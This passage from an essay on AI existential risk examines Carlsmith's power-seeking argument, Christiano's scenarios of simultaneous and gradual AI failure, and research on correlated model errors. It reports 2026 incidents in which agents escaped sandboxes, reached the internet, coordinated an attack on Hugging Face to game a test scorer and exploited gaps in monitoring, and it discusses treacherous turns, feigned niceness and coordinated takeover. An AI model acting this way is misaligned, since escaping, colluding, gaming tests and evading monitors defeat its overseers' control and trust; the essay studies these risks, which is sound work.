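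Carlsmith admits that harm from AI could be more immediate than harm from climate change, and easier to trace to whoever caused it. An anonymous reviewer of his report added that many more people can emit greenhouse gases than will be able to build APS systems. These differences make a response to AI more likely. The ozone layer may be a better comparison, since only a few companies made most of the chemicals that damaged it. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of those chemicals. But manufacturers could develop substitutes for them, and if premise 3 is true, there is no competitive substitute for a misaligned AI system.

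### From seeking power to getting it

As in Dung's argument, whether power-seeking succeeds depends partly on the opposition, and Carlsmith expects a world with APS systems to have much better defences than 2021 did, including other AI systems that people have managed to keep under control. He also warns against treating "better than human" as "able to do anything". A system that is better at hacking than any person may still be worse at it than a bank's security team with its own AI tools.

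He lists ways in which AI systems might gain power, and says that many of them have limits.

| Way to gain power | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Improving its own abilities | This can require computing power, data and trial and error, some of it in the physical world |
| Acting in secret | Governments, banks and computing centres will monitor for it, and laboratories and factories are hard to hide |
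| Hacking | Defences will improve too |
| Getting more computers | Others will want them as well, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars |
| Getting money | The amount depends on where the system starts and who competes with it |
| Taking over factories, power grids or weapons | This is harder wherever the equipment still needs people |
| Inventing new technology | Some research needs laboratories, workers and experiments |

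Most of these limits involve time and physical equipment, so they would slow down a system that had to build its own factory much more than one that could pay or threaten the people who run an existing one. Carlsmith mentions that AI systems could get human labour through payment, promises, persuasion or blackmail, and he thinks they could also gain influence by lobbying or spreading mistrust. Copies of a system might cooperate much better than groups of people do, which could be a substantial advantage.

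In a war, AI systems might survive biological weapons and restore themselves from backups, and they might have no location that anyone could target with a retaliatory missile. People would have advantages too, mainly because the world's infrastructure serves human needs. Carlsmith also points out that developers might succeed in training a system never to harm people directly, but that the system might still seek power peacefully, for example by selling useful services.

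Carlsmith concludes that getting from seeking power to having it, especially on a large scale, is "non-trivial". But he adds that strategically sophisticated systems are less likely to make attempts that would probably fail. The attempts we see from weak systems may therefore be a poor guide to how often strong ones would succeed.

### Corrective feedback loops

Correcting one system could make it easier to correct the next. Carlsmith thinks that after a serious incident, companies might recall products, governments pass laws and sign treaties, and engineers change their safety standards. A frightening enough failure might lead to a worldwide ban that would seem impossible in calmer times. Countries have limited technologies before. Nuclear accidents contributed to a large fall in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he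 would have predicted in 1950, and people have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons.

But these loops could fail. If AI capabilities rose very quickly, there would be little time to learn from each incident, and society would already be in upheaval. Even if they rose slowly, safety might be expensive or reduce performance, which researchers call an alignment tax. Suppose cautious and reckless companies each start with half the market, and caution reduces annual growth from 40% to 30%. After ten years, the cautious companies have about a third of the market, and their systems are a smaller part of any defence against the reckless ones.

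A misaligned system might also delay Bostrom's treacherous turn until years after deployment, because seizing power wasn't yet worth the risk. That could change if other misaligned systems disrupted society badly enough. A trillion dollars of such damage, the threshold in premise 4, would alarm governments, but it might also lead waiting systems to act. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate that Carlsmith cites, and humanity didn't come close to losing control of its future. But a virus can't plan further attacks to exploit the disruption it causes, as misaligned systems might.

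Humans might also fail to correct a system but still keep some power. For example, if it had made so many copies of itself that we could destroy them only by switching off the internet, we might decide to live with it. Carlsmith accepts that people could then share power with AI systems, but he doubts that the arrangement would last. Systems with long-term goals that had already taken power against our wishes would still have reasons to want more, and plenty of chances to get it.

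### How much rests on premise 5

Without premise 5, Carlsmith's argument supports a 13.5% chance that misaligned AI systems cause more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, but no conclusion about whether humans lose power. Treating premise 5 as certain raises the total probability from 5.1% to 12.8%. Treating premise 3 as certain has the same effect, because Carlsmith gives both premises a probability of 40%. By this test, how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power matters as much as whether we could stop the ones that do.

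The second result depends partly on the threshold in premise 4. If premise 4 required AI systems to cause more damage, it should get a lower probability, and premise 5 a higher one. The middle row of this table has Carlsmith's numbers. In the other rows, I chose the probability of premise 4 for illustration and calculated the probability of premise 5 from it, assuming that AI systems can't disempower humanity without passing all three thresholds.

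| Damage required in premise 4 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Both, if premises 1 to 3 are true | Total if premise 5 is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 90% | 29% | 26% | 17.8% |
| $1 trillion | 65% | 40% | 26% | 12.8% |
| $10 trillion | 40% | 65% | 26% | 7.9% |

The rows all describe the same world, and the overall risk is 5.1% in each. But premise 5 looks like the weakest part of the argument in the first row and a fairly strong one in the last. The 26% in the fourth column is a better guide to Carlsmith's view of the step from dangerous systems to human disempowerment, because it doesn't depend on where he put the threshold. Premise 4 includes part of that step, since a system that steals a million dollars is already seeking power, but the damage has to grow a millionfold to satisfy the premise.

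The threshold also concerns total damage, which could come from a single attack on a country's infrastructure or from a hundred thousand thefts of $10 million each. If the thefts were unconnected, they would hardly be a step towards losing control of civilisation, so premise 5 would be much less likely. A system could also gain great power while doing very little damage. If it lawfully bought half the world's companies, for example, it might not meet premise 4's threshold, but it would pose the danger that premise 5 describes.

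In an appendix, Carlsmith restates the argument with only three premises. He assigns probabilities of 65% to APS systems becoming possible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and 20% to deployed misaligned systems disempowering humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%.

The last of these three premises replaces premises 4 to 6, whose probabilities multiply to about 25%. Treating it as certain raises the total almost fivefold, to 23%, so the step from deployed systems to disaster affects the total more than any other part of the argument. But with premises 4 to 6 combined, a reader can't tell whether a low probability means that few systems would do serious damage or that people would stop them in time.

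### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked twelve people to review the report and give their own probabilities. The reviewers included Thorstad, Tarsney, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and David Wallace, Garfinkel, the forecaster Eli Lifland and the AI researcher Neel Nanda. The company Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records. The last column is the product of the other two.

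| Reviewer | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Software engineer on an AI research team | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 65% | 40% | 26% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% |
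| Superforecasters (median, May 2023) | 25% | 5% | About 1% |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| Academic computer scientist | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Far below 1% |

The eleven individual reviewers in the table gave premise 5 a median probability of 50%, a little above Carlsmith's estimate. But they disagreed widely, with answers ranging from almost 0% to 95%.

The software engineer's answers show why it helps to read the two columns together. The engineer expected warning shots and feedback loops to prevent high-impact failures, which is a reason to doubt premise 4. If the failures happened anyway, those safeguards would already have broken down, so disempowerment would be likely. Someone who expected the same safeguards to work only after a disaster would give premise 4 a high probability and premise 5 a low one.

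Kokotajlo thought a high-impact failure would very probably lead to disempowerment, because suitable warning shots might never come and civilisation would respond badly if they did. Thorstad doubted the disempowerment would be permanent. Levinstein wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems, and to human advantages other than intelligence. Nanda would have made warning shots a separate premise.

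In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares replaces everything after the first two steps of Carlsmith's argument with a single premise, so premise 5 is not a separate step. He agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks that figure is much too low. He gives a 95% chance of catastrophe once misaligned APS systems are in use. He expects an incompetent response, and thinks only a narrow range of systems would be strong enough to do great damage but weak enough for people to stop.

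The superforecasters rated the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did and the last three much less likely. They put the probability that all six are true at 1%. Carlsmith wrote in 2023 that he hadn't moved his estimates far towards theirs, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he was unsure how much to trust their forecasting record for questions decades away.

### Can humans stay in the competition?

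Aschenbrenner (2021), one of the reviewers who doubted premise 5, argues in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that society is a collection of "depraved agents" that keep each other in check. His example is China, an agent with 1.4 billion brains and the world's second-largest military. He says that many people consider it misaligned and that it probably seeks power. He worries about China, but notes that it hasn't taken over the world. He also points to Amazon, which is very powerful but which laws and markets more or less direct towards what people want.

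He expects the same to happen with AI. A misaligned system would enter a world full of other AI systems, many of them narrow tools that could defend computer networks. It would also need large physical computers, so a government could stop chip shipments at sea and destroy data centres with missiles. He thinks disaster would require either a sudden leap in capability or many systems deceiving us together for years.

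In replies within the same document, Carlsmith restates premise 5 more precisely than in his report. He is mainly worried that misaligned APS systems in general will be more capable than people with all the tools they can control, not that one system will be cleverer than everyone else. He imagines powerful systems that each try to maximise the clicks on a different website. They keep each other in check, as Aschenbrenner predicts, but no human institution can compete with any of them, and the future is devoted to maximising clicks.

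Carlsmith sees two ways for humans to remain competitive with misaligned AI systems. They could build aligned systems that are just as capable, which would solve the problem if it were possible. Or they could rely on other advantages, such as narrow AI tools, cyber defences, control over computing power and existing armies. He considers the second option mostly a temporary fix, because the misaligned systems would keep improving.

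He also doubts that controlling access to computers would be so easy. A trained system takes comparatively little computing power to run, so it might need only a small share of the world's computers to be dangerous. It could buy access or trick people into providing it. If we told one misaligned system to fight another, we would have to give it more autonomy and resources to help it win.

Aschenbrenner's examples of China and Amazon show that a powerful agent with bad goals doesn't automatically take over, but both depend on millions of people who can refuse to cooperate and whose interests overlap with everyone else's. Carlsmith's website example shows that a balance of power can leave humans out, but it starts after they have fallen behind. Premise 5 therefore depends largely on how long human advantages would last and what people did in the meantime. Aschenbrenner suggests that a frightening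 incident might lead to a moratorium, during which researchers could use narrower AI systems to solve alignment. Carlsmith agrees that early systems might help with alignment, but he thinks a worldwide moratorium would be hard to agree on, and that few systems would be dangerous enough to cause one without also being dangerous enough to take over.

### Correction in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

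More responses followed before the end of September. OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in the company's own tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

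OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as admitting that some agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used, and says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

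These incidents are close to what Carlsmith means by warning shots, since they involve escapes from closed environments and unauthorised access. On an optimistic reading, the response is also close to the feedback loops he describes. OpenAI noticed the behaviour, stopped commercially valuable work, held back a product and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Outsiders are also checking the companies' work. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Anthropic had given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, non-public material for the review. All this happened while the damage was far below a trillion dollars.

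On a pessimistic reading, the first pause didn't prevent the September escape, and the second lasted less than two weeks. Most of the repairs OpenAI described were to the systems' surroundings. It barred internet access, patched software and improved its monitoring, which makes escape harder but doesn't change what a model tries to do once it finds a way out. Carlsmith would probably count these as band-aids. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but according to The Straits Times, the two organisations hadn't verified this.

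The optimistic reading is more convincing about how quickly a company will react, and the pessimistic one about how thoroughly. We can't rule out from three months of incidents that a company will keep containing each new model just well enough. But the weakness in the monitoring makes it harder to learn from the next few years. If OpenAI reports fewer escapes in 2027, its models may be better aligned or better at hiding, or its defences may be stronger.

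The evidence also bears more on premise 4 than on premise 5. When companies catch misbehaving systems early, a trillion dollars of damage becomes less likely. Premise 5 applies once that damage has happened, when early corrections have already failed. The September incident was also easy to correct, because OpenAI could switch off a model that it was training itself. It would have been much harder to find copies on other people's computers or stop a competitor's system in another country.

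The accord faces a similar test. Its signatories lose little by keeping their promises while everyone else does the same, but a company that finds its best model unsafe may have to choose between honoring the accord and keeping its lead. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra although no law required it to. If a rival released a comparable model and took OpenAI's customers, we would learn more about premise 5 from OpenAI's response.

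## Many deployed systems failing at the same time

Carlsmith's fifth premise leaves open how separate acts of power-seeking would together disempower humanity. Paul Christiano described one way in 2019, in the second part of a post called *What failure looks like* (the first part concerns a gradual loss of control). In his scenario, AI systems of many kinds already run much of the economy, and then a large number of them fail at the same time. He thought the usual picture, in which one malicious system surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everybody, was probably wrong.

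### From useful to dangerous

During training, developers try out an enormous number of policies (ways of choosing what to do) and keep adjusting the ones that score well. Christiano worries that some would seek influence, as corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies do. If such a policy understood its situation, it would score well, because doing a job well is a good way to gain influence. As with Bostrom's treacherous turn, good results wouldn't prove that the policy was safe.

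Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. They might be common, because many different goals give a system reason to seek influence (instrumental convergence), while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes policies gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to benefit from pretending. Christiano finds this only partly reassuring, because if the system still understood its goal imperfectly when it became that clever, seeking influence a little more would raise its score as much as understanding the goal a little better.

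One commenter mentioned an AI system that learned to collect bonuses in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. A system seeking influence would presumably have finished to look trustworthy. Christiano replied that he worried more about training selecting directly for influence-seeking than about systems seeking influence to achieve a goal they had been given. The boat-racing system also had no information that anyone was supervising it, so we can't learn much from it about systems that do.

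An influence-seeking system has reason to behave well once it is deployed, because people will give it more to do if it gives good advice and earns money for its owners. If people favour systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming nice becomes the best way to get influence. A few systems will misbehave openly (Christiano's example is an automated company that runs off with the money), and people will deal with those.

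Meanwhile, society comes to depend on the rest. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to AI researchers, Christiano (2023) imagines AI systems running warehouses, factories and data centres, writing most code, making most trades and doing much of the fighting in any war. They would also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, because people would be too slow. He stresses that none of this is bad in itself and that he expects it in his optimistic futures too.

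A shock then occurs, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Before the shock, a system that tried to seize power would have lost the influence it had. But if people can no longer recover from many systems failing at once, a system may expect to have more influence after a catastrophe than it would get by cooperating. A few systems fail, the disturbance spreads and makes more fail, and frightened people make things worse.

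Christiano treats two kinds of failure together here. A system might break because conditions have become unlike anything in its training, or it might see an opportunity and take it. The two could look the same in the first week. But people can repair or replace broken systems, even if a terrible number of people die in the meantime, whereas influence-seeking systems would resist. Christiano says his scenario differs from an ordinary accident mainly because it leaves behind powerful systems that we probably can't get rid of. In this argument, people would lose control when many systems fail at once, and influence-seeking would prevent them from regaining it.

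He adds that it need not involve an obvious catastrophe. Military leaders might give an order one day and find that their largely automated forces ignore it. Any response they tried would depend on the same forces.

### Why no system has to be far ahead

Bostrom's argument requires one system that can defeat everyone else, while in Christiano's each system might only manage a port or check a bank's transactions. Christiano says in the talk that a single AI system behaving badly is generally not a problem, because others would oppose it or alert people. In his view, the risk depends on whether the systems could take over if they acted together. In 2023 he thought people would probably be fine even if every system trained with deep learning, the method behind modern AI, turned against them at once, but he expected this to change as people handed more work to AI.

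He describes two equilibria, or stable patterns of behaviour. In one, each system behaves because it expects the others to crush it if it doesn't. In the other, each joins the takeover because it expects the others to join. Similarly, an army officer who would gladly overthrow the government stays in his barracks until he believes the other regiments will move. The coup may then happen very quickly, although no regiment could have carried it out alone.

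### A thousand systems

Suppose society relies on 1,000 critical systems, each with a 1% chance of failing in any month. If they fail independently, about ten fail each month, and the chance of thirty or more failing in the same month is below one in a million. Repair crews would be busy but could plan their work.

Now suppose that all 1,000 systems share a flaw, and that each month there is a 1% chance of an event that triggers it in all of them. The average is still ten failures a month, but the failures now come 1,000 at a time, in about one month out of 100. Over ten years, the chance that they all fail together at least once is 1 − 0.99^120, or about 70%.

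The shared flaw would also be harder to notice. The more dangerous arrangement would have about a 55% chance of getting through the first five years without any failure, while the safer one would have had about 600 failures by then.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the same distinction using mathematical models, also with illustrative numbers. A fault stays local when each agent runs its own AI model, but it reaches every agent at once when the whole fleet shares one. Redundancy and better detection reduce only the risk from local faults. A backup that runs on the same model is likely to fail along with the system it backs up.

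Systems that react to one another could fail together even without a shared flaw. Suppose each of the 1,000 systems would join a revolt if it saw fifty others misbehave in the same month. If ten fail independently each month on average, fifty would practically never fail in the same month by chance, but a cyberattack that disrupted sixty would set off the other 940. As people came to rely more on the systems, a smaller revolt could succeed, and the threshold might fall to fifteen. Fifteen or more independent failures occur in about one month out of twelve, so chance alone would probably trigger a revolt within a year or two. This fits Christiano's remark that the situation becomes less stable the more easily the systems could take over together. But the example assumes that all 1,000 would revolt if they could do so safely, which the argument about training has to establish.

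### What could make failures coincide

One reason many deployed systems might fail at the same time is that they are alike. Copies of a model have identical weights, and different models learn from much of the same text. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), agents with overlapping training data and similar underlying models may converge on the same strategies without collaborating. But even identical systems can fail at different times if they are used differently.

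A shared trigger can make many systems fail at the same time. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how a single malicious prompt or unfamiliar situation can cause failures in every agent that runs on the same model. Their agreement may even be mistaken for a sign that they are right. A trigger can also affect systems that have little in common. If a few cloud companies host most of the world's AI, an outage at one of them stops a large share of it, regardless of who trained the models. In a financial market, each agent's trades change the prices that the others respond to, so shared errors can compound over time, as *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) points out.

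Finally, systems might coordinate deliberately, which requires them to communicate or at least predict one another. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports an experiment that separated deliberate coordination from similarity in behavior. When language models had no incentive to agree or disagree, their choices were still much more uniform than people's. Models this similar might need few messages to coordinate, since each could guess what the others would do. Keeping agents apart helps prevent deliberate coordination, but it doesn't fix a flaw they all share.

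### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Researchers have mostly measured how similar models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards to calculate how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This happened 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other, compared with 33% and 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

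Pairs from the same company agreed more often, but only by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend when it compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. This weakens the hope that variety will protect us, because people will presumably trust the accurate systems with critical work.

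Correlated errors also limit what we gain from asking several models. If the errors of *N* forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, then averaging their forecasts is worth about as much as averaging this many independent ones:

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models making rough numerical estimates. Thirty of them are therefore equivalent to about 1.65 independent estimators, and adding more could not raise that above 1.7. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

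Larger models from rival companies also tended to make similar errors in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). On 568 forecasting questions, the correlations between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Possible reasons include training on the same public internet, similar fine-tuning with human feedback and similar architectures.

Some of these shared errors may come from models preferring certain answer letters. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) found that this preference explained most of the pattern in which questions several models got wrong, and that little of the pattern remained after the answer options were reordered. The test was small, with 500 questions, but both of Kim and colleagues' leaderboards use multiple-choice questions from the same family. Letter preferences can't explain the results for forecasts and numerical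 estimates, which have no answer letters.

All these studies measure wrong answers, and two models can share a mistaken belief about chemistry without sharing goals. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether AI systems would revolt together. But anyone who uses one AI system to guard against another has to assume that the guard is an independent check, and the results undermine that assumption even when the systems come from different companies.

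### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face comes closer to what Christiano had in mind, because the agents acted together. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, and each was supposed to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 took part in the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack joined it.

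The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test. Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents wanted to convince the automated scorer that they had solved them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. The agents were mistaken about the scorer, which would have accepted answers they already had, so the attack did not improve their scores.

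The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. A large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Agents then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters before OpenAI's security team began stopping them on 19 July. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

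Many copies of a model can find one another, divide up a project and carry it out over several days without any person telling them to. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. One agent reasoned that it shouldn't attack an outside company, but went ahead after another agent told it to, as though the instruction were reason enough.

We can't tell from the incident which source of correlation mattered most, because all three were present. Most of the agents were copies of one internal model, many were stuck on impossible tasks, and they could talk to each other. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, roughly 5% of the activity came from a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. So we learn very little about whether models from different companies would join forces.

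The agents were trying to get a better test score and, as far as the two accounts show, not to gain lasting control over anything. No critical service depended on them. The investigators didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Some agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. OpenAI had also run the test without the safeguards it uses for its products. It later found that using ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce agents' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

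In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, says the incident feels to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating that developers had reported six months earlier. She is judging by the scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness of the behaviour, and she imagines a takeover that begins with agents establishing a hidden presence inside an AI company. A commenter replied that most of the ways AI might then overpower humanity would not be available within six months. Both could be right, because takeover in Christiano's scenario also requires society to depend on the systems, and the incident did not increase that dependence.

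### Would powerful systems keep order?

Richard Ngo objected in the comments on *What failure looks like* that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would police one another. By analogy, the world might not recover if every head of government staged a coup on the same day, but we don't expect this to happen.

Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that the systems might still gain more from a catastrophe. They might expect people to take back control otherwise, or hope to seize property in the confusion. People might also give them more power to deal with the emergency. He added that such failures can happen without much coordination, as when many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century. He thought today's leaders refrain from coups mostly because they wouldn't gain anything.

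Ngo thought that coordination would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. His objection is therefore strongest if power stays spread over very many systems. The Hugging Face agents coordinated in large numbers, but their task was impossible, so they had far less stake in the existing order than a system running a profitable bank would have.

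### Would variety and early failures protect us?

If the 1,000 systems were divided into ten groups of 100, each with its own flaw and its own trigger, the average number of failures would stay the same. But the chance of three or more groups failing in the same month at some point in ten years would be only about 1.4%. If society could cope with losing 200 systems at once, this variety would cut the risk of a loss it couldn't cope with from 70% to about 1.4%.

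This works only if the groups are separate, and company names are a poor guide to whether they are. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models behave instead of counting the companies that make them. A war could also trigger flaws in several groups at once, even if the flaws were different.

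In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine objections to using one algorithm for every decision of a certain kind, such as hiring, and find some considerations in favour of the practice. They also caution against the popular comparison with planting a single crop, which makes total failure more likely. But the objections they examine concern fairness and information, and their doubts don't extend to an algorithm that turns against its users. The comparison with crops seems reasonable in that case.

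Another hope is that small failures would come first and give us warning. Christiano agrees that they could be excellent evidence, for example if some systems' only goal was to control their own computers for thirty seconds. But like Carlsmith, he worries that developers would train away only the failures they could catch, leaving systems that wait for a bigger opportunity. And if people got very good at stopping small failures, there might be no medium-sized ones to alarm them.

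People can also miss a warning because they don't understand it, as happened at OpenAI. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp what this meant. Such mistakes are easier to fix than a system that deliberately waits, and OpenAI says it has since tightened its reporting rules.

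If the systems differ from one another, the more impatient or less clever ones will act too early and give the others away, and it is less likely that all of them will join in. If they are nearly identical, we should expect few early failures and very little resistance from the systems that haven't yet failed.

### Using AI for defence

Christiano expects good AI systems to keep bad ones in check in any future that goes well, but he doubts whether the good ones would stay good. Suppressing influence-seeking requires understanding more than the influence-seeker does, so once AI systems can outthink people, other AI systems will have to do the suppressing. Those systems would have gone through similar training and might seek influence themselves.

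Experiments with today's models give this some support, though they study mistakes rather than deliberate failures. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a small study in which using a checker from a different model family did not reduce the errors it shared with the models it checked. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those weaker than itself, partly because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although at least one model had the right answer for 98% of the questions.

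But a checker can be useful even if it isn't independent of what it checks. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement among several models was a good test of whether an answer was right, and it failed mainly where all the models shared a misconception. OpenAI found that if its current monitoring system had been running in July, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Deliberate betrayal would be harder to catch, because monitors might collude in the way Ngo and colleagues describe.

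Christiano was fairly hopeful about defence in his exchange with Carl Shulman under the 2019 post. He thought people would most likely solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Even if they failed, he expected them to avoid the crudest failures for a long time and to be able to build AI that helped defend them from other AI. Shulman thought such halfway outcomes were unstable. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to make better-aligned AI, and people who could no longer correct their systems to lose nearly everything. He could imagine one exception, in which AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan's remain under human control. Humanity would then lose most of its power but keep some say in the future, so even a failure on this scale might not be complete disempowerment.

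Shulman also complained that Christiano's wording had led readers to think no robot armies would be involved. Christiano agreed that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence. But he expected failure to come before robots could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways for things to go wrong than robots winning a clean war. He feared that dwelling on the armies would make unity look like a solution when it would only buy time. Shulman answered that AI would end up controlling the means of force either way, and that readers should know this.

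The exchange makes the end of the story clearer, but the middle is still vague. A later commenter who went back to the post for examples became less confident in the scenario because the post gives no way to tell a recoverable shock from an irrecoverable one. The commenter also asked whether AI systems would need to control armies or basic infrastructure. Christiano had written that any precise account of a catastrophe is bound to be unlikely. That is fair, but the argument still needs a rough account of how much people must have handed over to AI systems before they can't recover.

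### Removing the shared failure

The removal test gives a different result for each part of Christiano's argument.

| What we remove | What is left |
|---|---|
| Failing at the same time | Frequent failures that people and other AI systems can contain one by one |
| Influence-seeking | A disaster that might kill a great many people, after which the survivors could rebuild |
| Dependence on AI | Many systems misbehave at once, and people switch them off |
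| The shock | The systems might still coordinate, or automated institutions might stop obeying |

Failing at the same time is the step that connects power-seeking to human disempowerment. Christiano thinks one misbehaving system can generally be contained, so by his account little of this route is left without that step. Influence-seeking and dependence matter just as much to the conclusion that the loss is permanent. The shock matters least, because it is only one way for systems to learn that the others are about to act.

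Christiano says that some risk would remain if he cut almost any single point from his talk, but he means the risk from AI as a whole, which includes routes other than this one. He calls his conclusions speculative and puts their plausibility at tens of per cent. The step doesn't require every system to fail. If people could cope with losing 200 systems out of 1,000, then 300 influence-seeking ones failing together might be enough, and the number needed falls as people hand over more tasks.

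## Power passing gradually to many competing systems

Christiano's post also describes a slower way to lose control, without a revolt or shock. In its first part, "You get what you measure", companies, police forces and governments rely more and more on AI systems that are very good at reaching targets, and the targets gradually stop matching what people want.

### Targets that stop matching what people want

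Trial and error works well for results that are quick and easy to measure. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano gives the example of persuading Bob to vote for Alice, where a campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work. This method can't be used to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because the quality of that help can't be measured quickly. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between the two kinds of task, since it can search an enormous number of strategies for whichever scores best.

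Suppose a city trains police software to reduce reported burglaries. There are 1,000 burglaries a year, and victims report 800 of them. Better patrols would prevent 100 burglaries and cut the reports to 720. A longer reporting form would prevent no burglaries, but a quarter of the people who now report them would give up, leaving 600 reports. Software that has tried both will keep the longer form because it reduces reports more.

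The city would probably notice this and start surveying households instead. Christiano thinks such fixes will work for a while. But as the systems become more complex, people will need AI to judge the measures too, and that AI will learn from another measure. In his scenario, companies eventually earn most of their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and the police keep the public calm by hiding their own failures. Investors still own the companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is changing the world.

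There may never be a point when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, because people really would get richer for a while and the early stages would look much like ordinary lobbying. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. By the time people spread through the stars, their values would be only one weak influence among many, which Bales would call disenfranchisement.

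The systems in this story have to be misaligned, but none of them needs a plan to take over. Christiano presents the story as a result of failing to solve alignment. Something close to power-seeking does appear late in the story, when he says that millions of systems pursuing simple goals will together oppose large attempts at reform. If the police software only adjusted forms and patrols, the city could replace it as soon as people discovered the trick. The loss becomes hard to reverse if such systems can also influence whether anybody notices, or who gets to replace them.

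### The production web

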